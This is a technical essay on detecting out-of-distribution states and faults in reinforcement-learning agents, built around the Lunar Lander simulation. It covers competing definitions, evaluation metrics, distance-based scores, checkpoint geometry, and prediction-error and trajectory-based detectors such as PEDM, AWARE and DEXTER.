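# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Behaviour in Learned Agents with Geometric and Invariance Signals

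## What counts as out of distribution for a learned agent

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning system meets inputs unlike those it learned from. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers. A network trained to tell cats from dogs, for example, still answers "cat" or "dog" when shown a frog. The problem is more awkward for learned agents, which observe their surroundings, act, and then observe the results. Robot controllers and language models that use tools are both agents. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, collects a numerical reward, and settles on a policy, a rule that turns each observation into an action. An ordinary policy cannot decline to act, so it produces an action even in a state that never came up in training, and that action may give no sign that anything is wrong.

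A detector is meant to supply the missing warning. Its designers must first define what the agent has departed from, and they can do so in more than one way.

### The lunar lander

A small simulated spacecraft makes the possible answers concrete. Farama's *Lunar Lander* page documents the simulation, which belongs to Gymnasium, a widely used software library for reinforcement learning. The craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to come down on a pad at coordinates (0, 0). At each step the agent receives eight numbers,

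$$s = (x, y, v_x, v_y, \theta, \omega, c_1, c_2),$$

which give its position, its velocity, its tilt, its spin, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. It has four commands: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the main engine, fire the right engine. Reward goes up as the craft nears the pad, slows and levels out. A crash costs 100 points and a safe landing earns 100, and an episode (one whole flight) counts as a solution at 200 points or more. By default gravity is −10 in the simulator's units and there is no wind.

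Let $\pi$ be the policy and $P$ the environment's dynamics. At step $t$ the agent takes the action $a_t = \pi(s_t)$, and the next state comes from $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, so what the agent sees next depends on what it has just done. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for detectors, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) treat this dependence as the structural difference from image classification, where the next image does not depend on the classifier's previous output.

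One result is that the data are correlated over time. The simulator takes fifty steps per simulated second, so consecutive states are nearly identical, and 500 steps from one flight contain far less information than 500 separate flights would. One departure from familiar behaviour can also lead to another. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025), a paper on agents that learn from stored data, describes how an unfamiliar action carries an agent into unfamiliar states, and adds that chance in the physics can do the same to an agent that is acting normally. If the lander fires its left engine too long, it tilts and may need a correction the agent has seldom practised, and a poor correction tilts it further. The cause may therefore come thirty steps before a state looks strange.

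### Three ranges

The specified range is the set of conditions in which a system's designers say it may operate. Engineering standards define this more exactly as the operational design domain. The trained range is the set of situations that the training data covered. The range in which the agent actually performs well has to be mapped by testing, because it can't be determined from a document or a dataset.

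Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the gaps with a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the specified range. A rare European sign lies inside it, but too few training images show one. A third sign may appear in the data and still go unlearned, because of the way the developers set up the training. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give the range of good performance a formal definition for classifiers. They call it the model's scope,

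$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

the set of inputs $x$ on which the model's answer $f(x)$ matches the right answer $\Omega(x)$.

The lander's specified and trained ranges can easily differ. Suppose its designers promise safe landings in wind, but the agent learned under the default settings, with the wind off. Every windy flight is then inside the specified range but outside the trained one. The trained range can also include flights outside the specified one, because an agent that learns by trial and error crashes often at first. Its training data therefore include tumbling, upside-down descents that no designer would specify, and a detector fitted to all of that data would classify tumbling as normal. Mittag and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting their detectors to thirty flights by the finished policy.

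An agent can also cope with conditions it has never met. *Solving The Lunar Lander Problem under Uncertainty using Reinforcement Learning* (Gadgil, Xin and Xu, 2020) tested an agent trained with reliable engines by making the engines fail 20% of the time. Without retraining, the agent still averaged more than 100 points, compared with more than 200 in undisturbed flight. That is below the 200-point mark, so it coped only partly, but its performance did not collapse. Another test applied a random force at every step. Rewards were almost equal to those of undisturbed flights as long as the forces stayed roughly within what the engines could counter, and dropped when the forces grew much larger. Engine failure is the better example of an unfamiliar condition, because the paper does not make clear whether the agent in the second test had trained with the forces. A monitor that aborted every unfamiliar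 flight would have stopped many usable ones.

The more worrying mismatch is when a policy fails on inputs from its training distribution. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) tested a well-trained, publicly available lander policy with *Gimitest*, a tool for testing policies. They fixed the shape of the terrain and varied only the starting push, between −1000 and 1000 on each axis. The policy landed safely from most pushes but crashed or left the screen from others, and random testing found it especially unsafe when the push was downwards and to the right. The environment's source code, *lunar_lander.py*, draws the starting push uniformly from the same interval on each axis, so a hard push down and to the right is as likely in training as any other. A detector that had learned the normal range of starts perfectly would not have flagged any of these pushes.

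The size of a change in an agent's environment can be a poor predictor of its effect on the agent. *Do Earth-Trained Humanoid Controllers Walk on the Moon?* (2026) reports that controllers trained in Earth gravity stayed upright in 64% to 75% of ten-second trials in lunar gravity on flat, rigid ground. Controllers trained in lunar gravity fell in every trial in Earth gravity, typically within two seconds. The difference in gravity is the same in both directions, so its size alone could not have predicted which controllers would fall.

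Guérin and colleagues conclude from mismatches of this kind that a monitor should be judged by the errors it catches, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error. In one of their examples, brightening a set of test images cut a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. There is no principled point in that sequence at which the images stop belonging to the training distribution, but it is clear which of the classifier's answers are wrong. Their conclusion seems right for classifiers but is harder to apply to agents, because a single action seldom has a right answer to check against. Many different policies can be equally good, and it may not be apparent that an engine burn was bad until the craft hits the ground several seconds later. People who monitor agents therefore often use unfamiliarity instead, and how well it indicates danger has to be measured case by case.

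### Observations, dynamics and behaviour

Out-of-distribution cases differ in what has changed as well as in range. Sometimes the craft flies as it always did and only its readings are wrong. Mittag and colleagues imitate this by adding noise to recorded readings, setting some of them to zero, or replacing them with readings from up to ten steps earlier. Each delayed reading is a genuine state from a normal flight, so nothing about it looks odd until someone compares it with the command paired with it.

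In other cases the dynamics change, so the same state and command lead to a different next state. Mittag and colleagues multiply each step's change of state by a constant to roughly imitate a shift in mass or engine strength. In a subtler version, they do this only on steps when the agent fires the main engine.

Behaviour can also be unusual, depending on both the state and the action. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization* counts an action as out of distribution when the policy that gathered the data does not choose it in that state, even if the action is common in other states. For example, a lander routinely fires its main engine during descent, but doing so with both legs already on the pad would be very unusual.

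A real fault can fall under more than one of these divisions. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice spoils the camera images and also makes the road slippery. A stuck engine on the lander is another mixed case. The policy still issues sensible commands, so the command log looks normal, but the physics looks wrong because the craft no longer responds to those commands. Someone watching the screen would see strange behaviour.

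### The dispute over definitions

Researchers have disagreed about which of these changes count as out of distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) remarked that reinforcement learning had no common understanding of the term, and proposed a strict definition. It uses the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent's task, which consists of states, actions, rewards, starting conditions and a transition function (the $P$ above). They count only severe disturbances that alter the transition function, which excludes sensor noise because it doesn't change the underlying process. A disturbance is minor if any policy should perform as before, in which case no alarm is due, and severe if the policy should perform worse. This ties the definition to performance,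 so it is unclear how to classify a real change in a lander's engines that the agent copes with. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that working with only these two extremes may oversimplify.

Nasvytis and colleagues object that this leaves no name for detecting faulty observations, the subject of much earlier work, and that agents in the real world may face faulty observations and changed dynamics at once. They call a change in what the agent observes a sensory anomaly and a change in the dynamics a semantic anomaly, and use "generalized out-of-distribution detection" for detecting either. Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Danesh and Fern had already made nearly the same distinction in 2021, and the complaint against their version is mainly that its labels do not match those used in the rest of machine learning.

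Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) raise a more substantial objection in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. An agent can reach a state it rarely saw in training even when its sensors work and the physics is unchanged. They call this case state-based, as opposed to environment-based, and argue that definitions based on changed dynamics miss it. They define a single transition (a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows) as out of distribution if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. But their state-based class also includes states whose outcomes are inherently random, however often the agent has visited them, which departs from the ordinary sense of "unlike the training data".

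*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the most modest definition of "out of distribution", using it to mean only that training and deployment conditions differ. Whether they differ in the starting states, observations, dynamics, rewards or some combination is a separate question. This is probably the most workable definition, provided one also says which range is meant. An out-of-range case is then a situation or stretch of behaviour outside the specified range, the trained range or both.

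### Geometric and invariance signals

A geometric signal is a score based on distance, direction or shape. The detector represents each state, transition or pattern of activity inside the agent's network as a point in a space, and the score measures where a new point lies relative to the normal ones. For example, a lander descending fast and on its side, just above the ground, is far from every point in a set of successful landings. The late sensor readings are harder to detect because each one, taken alone, lies among the normal points. Separating them from normal readings requires a space that includes the actions or the order of events.

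An invariance signal scores how badly a policy breaks a relation that should still hold after its input is changed. For example, if the lander's situation is mirrored left to right, by swapping the legs and reversing the sideways position, sideways velocity, tilt and spin, a policy that respects the symmetry will fire the right engine where it previously fired the left. This is equivariance, in which transforming the input changes the output in a known, matching way. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same. Software testers have long used a similar device, the metamorphic relation, to check programs whose correct output nobody can state in advance. Gross and colleagues applied one to a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. If the policy succeeds from some starting position, it should also succeed from an easier one with the pole closer to upright, but they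 found more than 100 cases in which it did not. They also point out that such relations are necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

### Scores, alarms and errors

Whatever signal it uses, a detector gives each case a score $z$, with higher scores meaning less normal. A monitor adds a threshold and a response, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold. A false alarm is a normal case above the threshold, and a miss is an abnormal case at or below it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

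The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector separates abnormal cases from normal ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half, so a detector that scores at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5. Suppose three normal cases score 1, 2 and 4, and two abnormal ones score 3 and 5. The abnormal case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

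The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is closer to what an operator needs to know. It is the share of normal cases that trigger an alarm when the threshold is set just low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal ones. A detector no better than chance scores about 0.95. Mittag and colleagues report both this rate and the AUROC for a detector that predicts the lander's next state and scores the error. When they made each step's change of state 1.15 times its normal size, the AUROC was 0.61 and the false-alarm rate 0.70. At 2.2 times, they were 0.93 and 0.17. Although an AUROC of 0.93 is high, a false-alarm rate of 0.17 at fifty steps per simulated second means eight or nine false alarms per second of normal flight, if each step can raise one.

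Both measures need examples of abnormal cases, and an operator has none for a fault that has not happened yet. The usual way round this is to set the threshold from normal cases alone. One keeps back a calibration set of $n$ normal cases that played no part in fitting the detector, scores them, and sees where the new score falls. The conformal p-value expresses the result as

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at or above the new one}}{n + 1}.$$

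Each of 99 normal flights gets a single score, such as the highest score at any of its steps. If 4 of them score at least as high as the new flight, then $p = (1 + 4)/(99 + 1) = 0.05$. The added 1s count the new flight itself, so $p$ is always above zero, and with 99 calibration flights it is at least 0.01, however unusual the new flight is. An operator who raises an alarm whenever $p$ is 0.05 or less should see false alarms on at most about 5% of normal flights. This requires conditions that successive steps of one flight do not generally meet. The p-value ranks the new flight against normal ones, so a value of 0.05 does not mean a 95% chance that something is wrong. A lander heading for a crash from a familiar starting push may rank as ordinary.

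## Distance from the training data

To build a distance detector, the designer first picks a representation, the list of numbers $x$ that describes each case. For the lander this could be the eight state variables, those eight plus the engine command, or the activity of one layer inside the policy's network. The designer then fits the detector to normal cases only. Mittag and colleagues used thirty flights of up to 500 steps each, which gives at most 15,000 points. In operation, the detector converts each new case to the same representation and computes its score $z$.

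### Four formulas

The oldest of the common scores is the Mahalanobis distance, which dates from 1936. In its squared form it is

$$z = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the normal data and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how widely each variable spreads and how each pair of variables moves together. If some variables hardly vary, $\Sigma$ is difficult to invert reliably, so in practice designers often add a small constant to its diagonal.

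Take two lander variables, height and speed of descent, and standardise them so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose their correlation in normal flights is 0.8, because the craft falls fast while it is high and slows as it nears the pad. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.6\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.36}.$$

The states (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both two standard deviations from average in height and speed, so separate limits on the two variables would not distinguish them. The first is high and falling fast, and it scores 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4. The second is just as high but is barely falling, or even climbing, and it scores 14.4/0.36 = 40. If the normal data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 11% of normal states score 4.4 or more, and about two in a billion score 40 or more.

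The state (−2, 2), in which the craft is close to the ground and falling fast, also scores 40. This is much more dangerous than lingering high up, but the formula measures only how unusual the combination of height and speed is.

States with equal Mahalanobis scores form an ellipsoid around the mean, so the score suits data that form a single cloud of that shape. The lander's data don't quite fit, because each leg contact is either 0 or 1, while its mean is a fraction that no real state has. If normal flights form two clusters, one in the air and one on the pad, the mean can fall in the empty space between them. A state that no normal flight visits would then be scored as highly typical.

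Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem. The detector keeps the normal points themselves and computes

$$z = \lVert x - x^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest normal point to $x$. The normal data can form two clusters, or a ring, or any other shape, as long as the stored points cover it densely. With $k = 1$, a single freak case among the stored points makes everything around it look normal, and a larger $k$ reduces that risk. The formula does assume that straight-line distance means something in the chosen representation. Recording height in centimetres instead of metres would change which points count as neighbours, whereas the plain Mahalanobis distance would stay the same because the covariance matrix absorbs the change of units.

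Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every normal point and adds the bumps up. For $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, with a bump shape $K$ and a width $h$,

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right), \qquad z = -\log\big(\hat p(x) + \epsilon\big),$$

where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents the logarithm of zero. This too allows any shape, but it assumes that the density of normal data varies smoothly over distances of about $h$. If $h$ is too small, the gaps between normal points look abnormal, and if it is too large, the edges of the normal region blur.

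Density estimates also get worse as the number of variables grows, because a fixed number of points covers a larger space more thinly. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared detectors on six simulated tasks and averaged the AUROC over four kinds of fault. Kernel density scored higher than Mahalanobis distance on the lander (0.82 to 0.75) and on a swinging two-link arm with six state variables (0.70 to 0.65). It scored lower on all four tasks with 17 or more variables, including a simulated humanoid with 45 (0.67 to 0.96). This pattern is consistent with dimension being the main problem, though the tasks differ in other ways too. Kernel density was also about a thousand times slower per step, since it compares each new state with many stored ones.

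Reconstruction error is less obviously a distance. An autoencoder is a network with two halves, an encoder $f$ that squeezes the input into fewer numbers and a decoder $g$ that tries to rebuild it. After training on normal data alone, the score is the squared error of the rebuilt input:

$$z = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2.$$

This method assumes that normal data lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and that the network rebuilds points well only if they are near that surface and among the normal data. The second assumption can fail. In the two-variable example, the best linear autoencoder with a one-number code keeps only a point's position along the diagonal where height and speed are equal. It rebuilds (2, 2) exactly, for a score of 0, and turns (2, −2) into (0, 0), for a score of 8. But it also rebuilds (20, 20) exactly, although that state is twenty standard deviations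 from the mean on both variables and has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 444. A nonlinear autoencoder can make the same kind of mistake in places that are harder to find.

### Distances inside the policy

Raw variables are a poor choice when the agent sees images, because a screen contains thousands of pixels and most of them say little on their own. An early answer for reinforcement learning came from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who took the representation from the policy itself. They recorded the activity $f(s)$ of the policy network's last layer before the output, while the agent played Atari video games, and compressed it to 50 numbers. They then grouped the recorded states by the action the agent took, fitted a separate mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ for each action $c$, and scored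 a new state by its distance to the nearest group:

$$M(s) = \min_c \,(f(s) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (f(s) - \mu_c).$$

On the lander this would give four clouds, one for each engine command, which is a looser assumption than a single cloud.

Zhang and colleagues derived their threshold from theory. If each group follows a bell curve, the squared distance from a normal state to the centre of its own group follows a chi-squared distribution, and standard tables give the value that only 5% of normal states should exceed. In their proof, they apply the same distribution to the smallest of the squared distances to the group centres, which isn't quite right. The smallest distance can't be larger than the distance to the state's own group, so under their assumptions the false-alarm rate would be 5% or lower. The bigger concern is that network activity may not follow a bell curve.

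Results from one test suggest that a plain Mahalanobis detector often fails to distinguish familiar states from unfamiliar ones. Half the screens came from the game the agent had learned and half from a different game, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The plain detector was within about one percentage point of 50% in eight of the twelve pairings of games. A robust version, which estimated each group's mean and covariance from the most tightly packed subset of its points, was right more than 80% of the time in ten of the twelve. Robust fitting is meant for contaminated data. The data here were clean, but stray points among the normal states had probably inflated the plain detector's covariance estimate. The threshold may also explain part of the failure, since a detector that never raises an alarm scores 50% on this test however well it ranks the states.

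Later systems applied the same formula to different representations. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) describes a controller that learns a compressed representation of its physical measurements, instead of using the policy's features, and uses the distance to switch between the learned policy and a second controller. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025), a rice-scooping robot turns each observation into 1,056 numbers, most of them summaries of two camera images. A covariance matrix for that many variables has 558,096 distinct entries to estimate, compared with 36 for the lander's eight variables.

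### Why the representation matters as much as the formula

A detector can't recover a difference that its representation doesn't preserve. Training rewards a policy network for choosing good actions, so the network may drop anything that doesn't affect the choice. If a lander's policy ignored sideways drift at high altitude, for example, its internal features would be nearly the same for normal and abnormal drift, and all four formulas would miss the abnormal drift. The same limit applies to distances computed on language models' internal activations.

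Adding information doesn't always help either. In their six-task comparison, Mittag and colleagues measured Mahalanobis distance on the state alone and on the state and action together. With the action included, the AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.87 on the two-link arm but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 on the lander. The two versions estimate the covariance somewhat differently, so the action may not explain the whole change.

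Most of the systematic evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined 44 models and traced the uneven performance of Mahalanobis detection to the lengths of the feature vectors, which varied far more than they would under a Gaussian distribution. Dividing each vector by its length, which leaves only its direction, consistently improved detection. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) also reports that performance depends strongly on the representation. Performance correlated with how many dimensions the normal data occupy locally and how quickly the spread within a class shrinks from its widest direction to its narrower ones.

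Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 detection scores on two types of image network with four training datasets to see which kinds of score work best on which models. They sorted the unfamiliar images into near, middle and far groups by how much they differed from the training images. On a convolutional network, an older design that scans an image with small filters, scores computed mainly from the classifier's raw outputs did best on the near group, while scores based on the geometry of the features did best as the images became more different. On a fine-tuned vision transformer, a newer design, reconstruction error and related scores were among the best at every distance.

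To explain the difference, they measured how far each network had gone towards neural collapse, a state in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point and the class centres spread out evenly. Networks with similar collapse measurements tended to rank the detectors similarly, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. Which family of detectors does well is therefore correlated with the representation, and also depends on how unfamiliar the images are. These results don't show that the representation causes the difference or matters more than the detector's formula.

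The link was also tested in practice. A predictor trained on one convolutional architecture was given only the collapse measurements of networks from another, and recommended about eight of the 22 detectors for each network. The best detector on the list came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest single detector did. But this compares the best of about eight detectors with just one. Random lists of the same length also beat the single detector, by roughly 30% to 60%. On 47 models trained on a larger image collection, random lists did about as well as the predictor's. An operator would still have to pick one detector from the list without knowing which was best.

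This is a reason for anyone building an agent monitor to test several representations as well as several formulas. The study doesn't show which to choose, because it covers only image classification, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that the results may not carry over to changes that unfold over time.

### Curvature and topology rank models, not cases

Geometry can also help earlier, when developers choose which version of a trained model to deploy. Developers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training. Two checkpoints that perform equally well on familiar data may perform very differently on unfamiliar data, which the developers may not have yet. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, proposed a method called TORRICC that ranks checkpoints using only familiar data.

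For each class of images, TORRICC builds a graph in which two images are joined if each is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in the network's features. Closer pairs get stronger links. It then computes two quantities. The first, which the paper calls torsion, is

$$\tau = \sum_{\lambda_i > 0} \log \lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that encodes which points are joined and how strongly. Torsion is related to the number of different ways to connect all the points without making a loop, so redundant links tend to raise it. With equal link strengths, three points joined in a line have a torsion of log 2, and three joined in a triangle have log 2.25.

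The second quantity is Ollivier–Ricci curvature. To find it for two linked points $u$ and $v$, one spreads a unit of sand over the neighbours of $u$ and another over the neighbours of $v$, and works out the least effort $W_1$ needed to rearrange the first pile into the second. With $d(u,v)$ as the distance between the points,

$$\kappa(u,v) = 1 - \frac{W_1}{d(u,v)}.$$

A link's curvature is high when the two points it joins share most of their neighbours. Every link in the triangle has a curvature of 0.5, and every link in the line has 0. Hazratian and Zia expect robust models to have low torsion and high curvature, so the triangle looks worse than the line on torsion and better on curvature. Their GeoScore is standardised torsion minus standardised curvature.

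The main experiment used checkpoints of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and compared the geometry with accuracy on shifted versions of the test set. A rank correlation of 1 or −1 means that two orderings agree perfectly or are exactly reversed. Torsion had a rank correlation of −0.88 with accuracy, and curvature had +0.68. Two simpler statistics correlated more strongly with accuracy. The average length of the feature vectors reached −0.91, and a measure of how unevenly the features spread across directions reached +0.93.

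Selecting a checkpoint by torsion gave Hazratian and Zia the best one, with an accuracy of 89.75%, compared with 71.25% for curvature and 86.25% for GeoScore. The best checkpoint came from epoch 199 (the 199th pass through the training data), apparently the last one saved, so keeping the final model would have worked just as well. In a second test, on corrupted images from a different collection, the checkpoint selected by torsion came within about half a percentage point of the best, but it was from epoch 20. The paper describes the same checkpoints and the same measurements on familiar data in both tests, so a score that never uses the unfamiliar images should have led to the same checkpoint both times.

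*TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026), a follow-up, deals with cases where torsion and curvature disagree. It adds measures of topology, meaning how many loops and separate pieces the graphs contain, and learns how much weight to give each measure. It learns the weights without unfamiliar data, favouring those that keep the score steady when the features are rotated or slightly blurred, and make it worse when labels or features are shuffled.

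On 21 checkpoints, TopoGeoScore's rank correlation with accuracy on a newly collected test set was −0.945, compared with −0.913 for torsion alone. On corrupted images the gain was smaller, from −0.629 to −0.641. In both cases TopoGeoScore ranked the whole list better but picked the same checkpoint as torsion. The steadiness requirement seems to matter most. Without it, the correlation on corrupted images was slightly stronger, but the chosen checkpoint was 71% accurate instead of 93%. The supporting tests on larger image models and on language models used only five models each.

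Both methods give one number per trained model. They could in principle help a developer choose among twenty saved versions of a lander policy, perhaps with the four engine commands in place of image classes, though neither paper tests agents of this kind. The number stays fixed during flight, so it can't flag a strange state or a failing engine. GeoScore standardises its components within one training run and is meant only for comparisons inside that run, so it isn't an absolute grade.

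### A late reading looks normal

The four distance formulas do score single cases, but they share a blind spot when the representation is a single state. Suppose the lander's sensors begin to report everything ten steps late, which is a fifth of a second. The reading at step $t$ is then $s_{t-10}$, and its score is

$$z(s_{t-10}),$$

exactly what the detector computed ten steps earlier when the sensors were working. The delayed flight produces the same scores as the normal one, only later. This holds for any formula that looks at one state at a time, so a better density estimate or a larger autoencoder wouldn't help. Mittag and colleagues accordingly describe detectors of this type as blind to the fault.

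A real delay, unlike one added to a recording afterwards, would also affect the policy's actions. The policy would correct for a tilt that had already changed, and the craft might start to sway. The swaying could carry it into states that a distance detector would flag as unusual, but by then the fault would already be affecting the flight.

If the representation includes the engine command, a delayed reading and the command paired with it can be rare together even though each is common alone, like the height and speed in (2, −2). This signal is only intermittent, because when the policy issues the same command now as it did ten steps ago, the delayed readings before and after that command still fit it perfectly. On the lander, the best of the eight detectors that Mittag and colleagues tried reached an AUROC of only about 0.70 on delayed readings, even though it took the command into account.

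## Prediction errors and the shape of trajectories

A late sensor reading shows up in the order of events, because the lander appears to respond to each engine burn later than it should. To catch this fault, a detector has to score how one state leads to the next, or the shape of a longer stretch of flight.

### Predicting the next state

Scoring a single transition requires a forward model, a function $f$ that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The designer records normal flights and fits $f$ to them, usually by minimising the squared error

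$$\sum_t \lVert f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2 .$$

The detector computes $f(s_t, a_t)$ and uses the gap between this prediction and the next reading as its score. Suppose the lander is falling at a speed of 0.50 when the policy fires the main engine, and that in normal flights such a burn slows it to 0.48. If the engine is dead, gravity speeds the lander up to 0.53 instead. Landers often fall at 0.53 in normal flights, so a state distance would stay low, but the reading differs from the prediction by 0.05 after a single failed burn. Learned models become unreliable when they predict many steps ahead, but, as Haider and colleagues point out, a detector needs to predict only one step at a time.

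Large prediction errors can also occur during normal behaviour. At touchdown, a leg may stick or bounce, and speed and tilt change abruptly, so even a good model's predictions are often wrong. An error threshold high enough to avoid flagging normal landings would miss small faults in the air.

Haider and colleagues deal with this by using a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM. It consists of five neural networks, each of which predicts a bell curve for every state variable instead of a single value. The width of the curve allows for randomness in the outcome. Each network learns from a different random resample of the data, so disagreement between the networks reflects what the data leave uncertain. At each step the detector draws 200 candidate next states from each network, and the score is the smallest error among the 1,000:

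$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \; \frac{1}{d} \left\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \right\rVert^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of state variables, $m$ runs over the networks and $k$ over the draws. One good candidate is enough to make a transition count as normal. At touchdown the candidates scatter widely, and some will usually be near the truth. In mid-air they cluster tightly, so a dead engine leaves the observed state far from all of them. With a vast number of candidates, one would fall close to any outcome at all and the score would become useless, but Haider and colleagues did not run into this with 1,000.

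They also tried scoring the spread of the candidates, which doesn't require the actual outcome. On four simulated robots, this gave AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.74, compared with 0.85 to 0.96 for the smallest error. They guess that the networks often make the same confident mistake in abnormal states, so their predictions agree but are all wrong.

### Faults that a good policy hides

Prediction errors most clearly outperform state distance when the policy compensates for the fault. Haider and colleagues changed the robots' masses, pushed on them, or altered the policy's commands before they took effect. On a cart that balances a pole, PEDM reached an AUROC of 0.96 for the severe versions of these disturbances, while no detector using states alone exceeded 0.55. The policy corrected the disturbances so well that the cart stayed in familiar states, so state distance could not reveal the fault.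 The policy compensated less well on a running robot, losing 15% of its reward, and there plain nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.92, compared with 0.93 for PEDM.

The cart result fits slightly awkwardly with Haider and colleagues' own definitions, since they call a disturbance severe when the policy should perform worse, and here the policy lost only 2% of its reward. An operator might still want to know that a motor is weakening before the policy can no longer compensate. But the alarm then indicates a change in the machine, and it would be a mistake to interpret it as a sign that the agent is failing, which is roughly how *Self-adapting Robotic Agents* interprets it.

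That paper, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), describes a robot that compares the predictions of its world model (a learned model of how its surroundings respond) with what then happens. The paper assumes that when the prediction error is high, the policy is also uncertain, because the world model and the policy learned from the same data. On the cart, the errors rose while the policy was almost unaffected.

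When Haider and colleagues changed the physics or the commands by only about 1%, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58, close to guessing. These changes reduced the policies' reward by at most 1%, so an operator could probably accept the missed detections.

State density still works best for some faults. In their lander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues found that kernel density did best when they shifted all the readings to a new range (0.997) and when an engine command got stuck (0.919). A stuck command soon puts the lander in states that never occur in normal flight. But whenever the policy outputs the same command that is stuck, the transition is normal, so a forward model's prediction error is no higher than usual.

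### A crane watched by cameras

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, where readings are clean. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a real robotic crane that people steered by joystick. They trained a world model entirely in simulation, randomly varying properties such as motor strength. A second network learned to estimate those properties from the crane's recent movements. AWARE produces two scores, one for how far the estimated properties have moved from normal and one for how badly the world model predicts the next state. Both are Mahalanobis distances from a set of normal runs.

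A detector of this kind can miss a failing motor if its world model receives up-to-date estimates of motor strength, because the model can then adjust to the fault and predict the motor's movements accurately. Beddow and colleagues avoid this by giving the world model the estimates from normal operation. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a similar precaution in Check-VLA, a system that checks a robot's planned actions against a world model with frozen parameters.

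The crane test covered 240 runs, of which 80 were normal, 40 included a collision with the load and 120 had a motor slowed to between 75% and 0% of its normal speed. AWARE was 3% better than the best alternative with precise motion tracking and 26% better with ordinary cameras, whose estimates of the crane's position are much noisier. It identified the failing motor in 88% of cases when the slowdown was within the range it had trained on. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector that here scored each moment separately, did no better than random scores on the camera data.

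### Summaries of ten steps

A forward model judges each transition separately, so it can miss a disturbance that is ordinary at every step and odd only as a sequence. Nasvytis and colleagues built tests around this weakness. They trained policies and detectors with random noise already present, then changed how the noise at one step related to the noise before it. In the simplest case,

$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

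where $Y_t$ is the noise, $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh random value and $\phi$ is, for example, 0.95. A smudge on a camera lens has a similar effect, because it pushes successive readings in the same direction. PEDM had learned to allow for noise of about that size, and its AUROC averaged 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the physical state.

Their own detector, DEXTER, uses the last ten readings of each state variable. A software library computes 794 statistics from each ten-step window, such as its median, its number of peaks and how strongly each value correlates with earlier ones. A separate isolation forest for each variable scores these statistics, and DEXTER averages the scores. An isolation forest makes random cuts through the data until each point stands alone, and unusual points tend to need fewer cuts. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 28 of the 30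 tests with noisy observations or noisy physics. DEXTER+C, a version that adds up scores over time, took about 20 steps to detect correlation in a signal of pure noise, while PEDM with the same addition failed to detect it within 200 steps.

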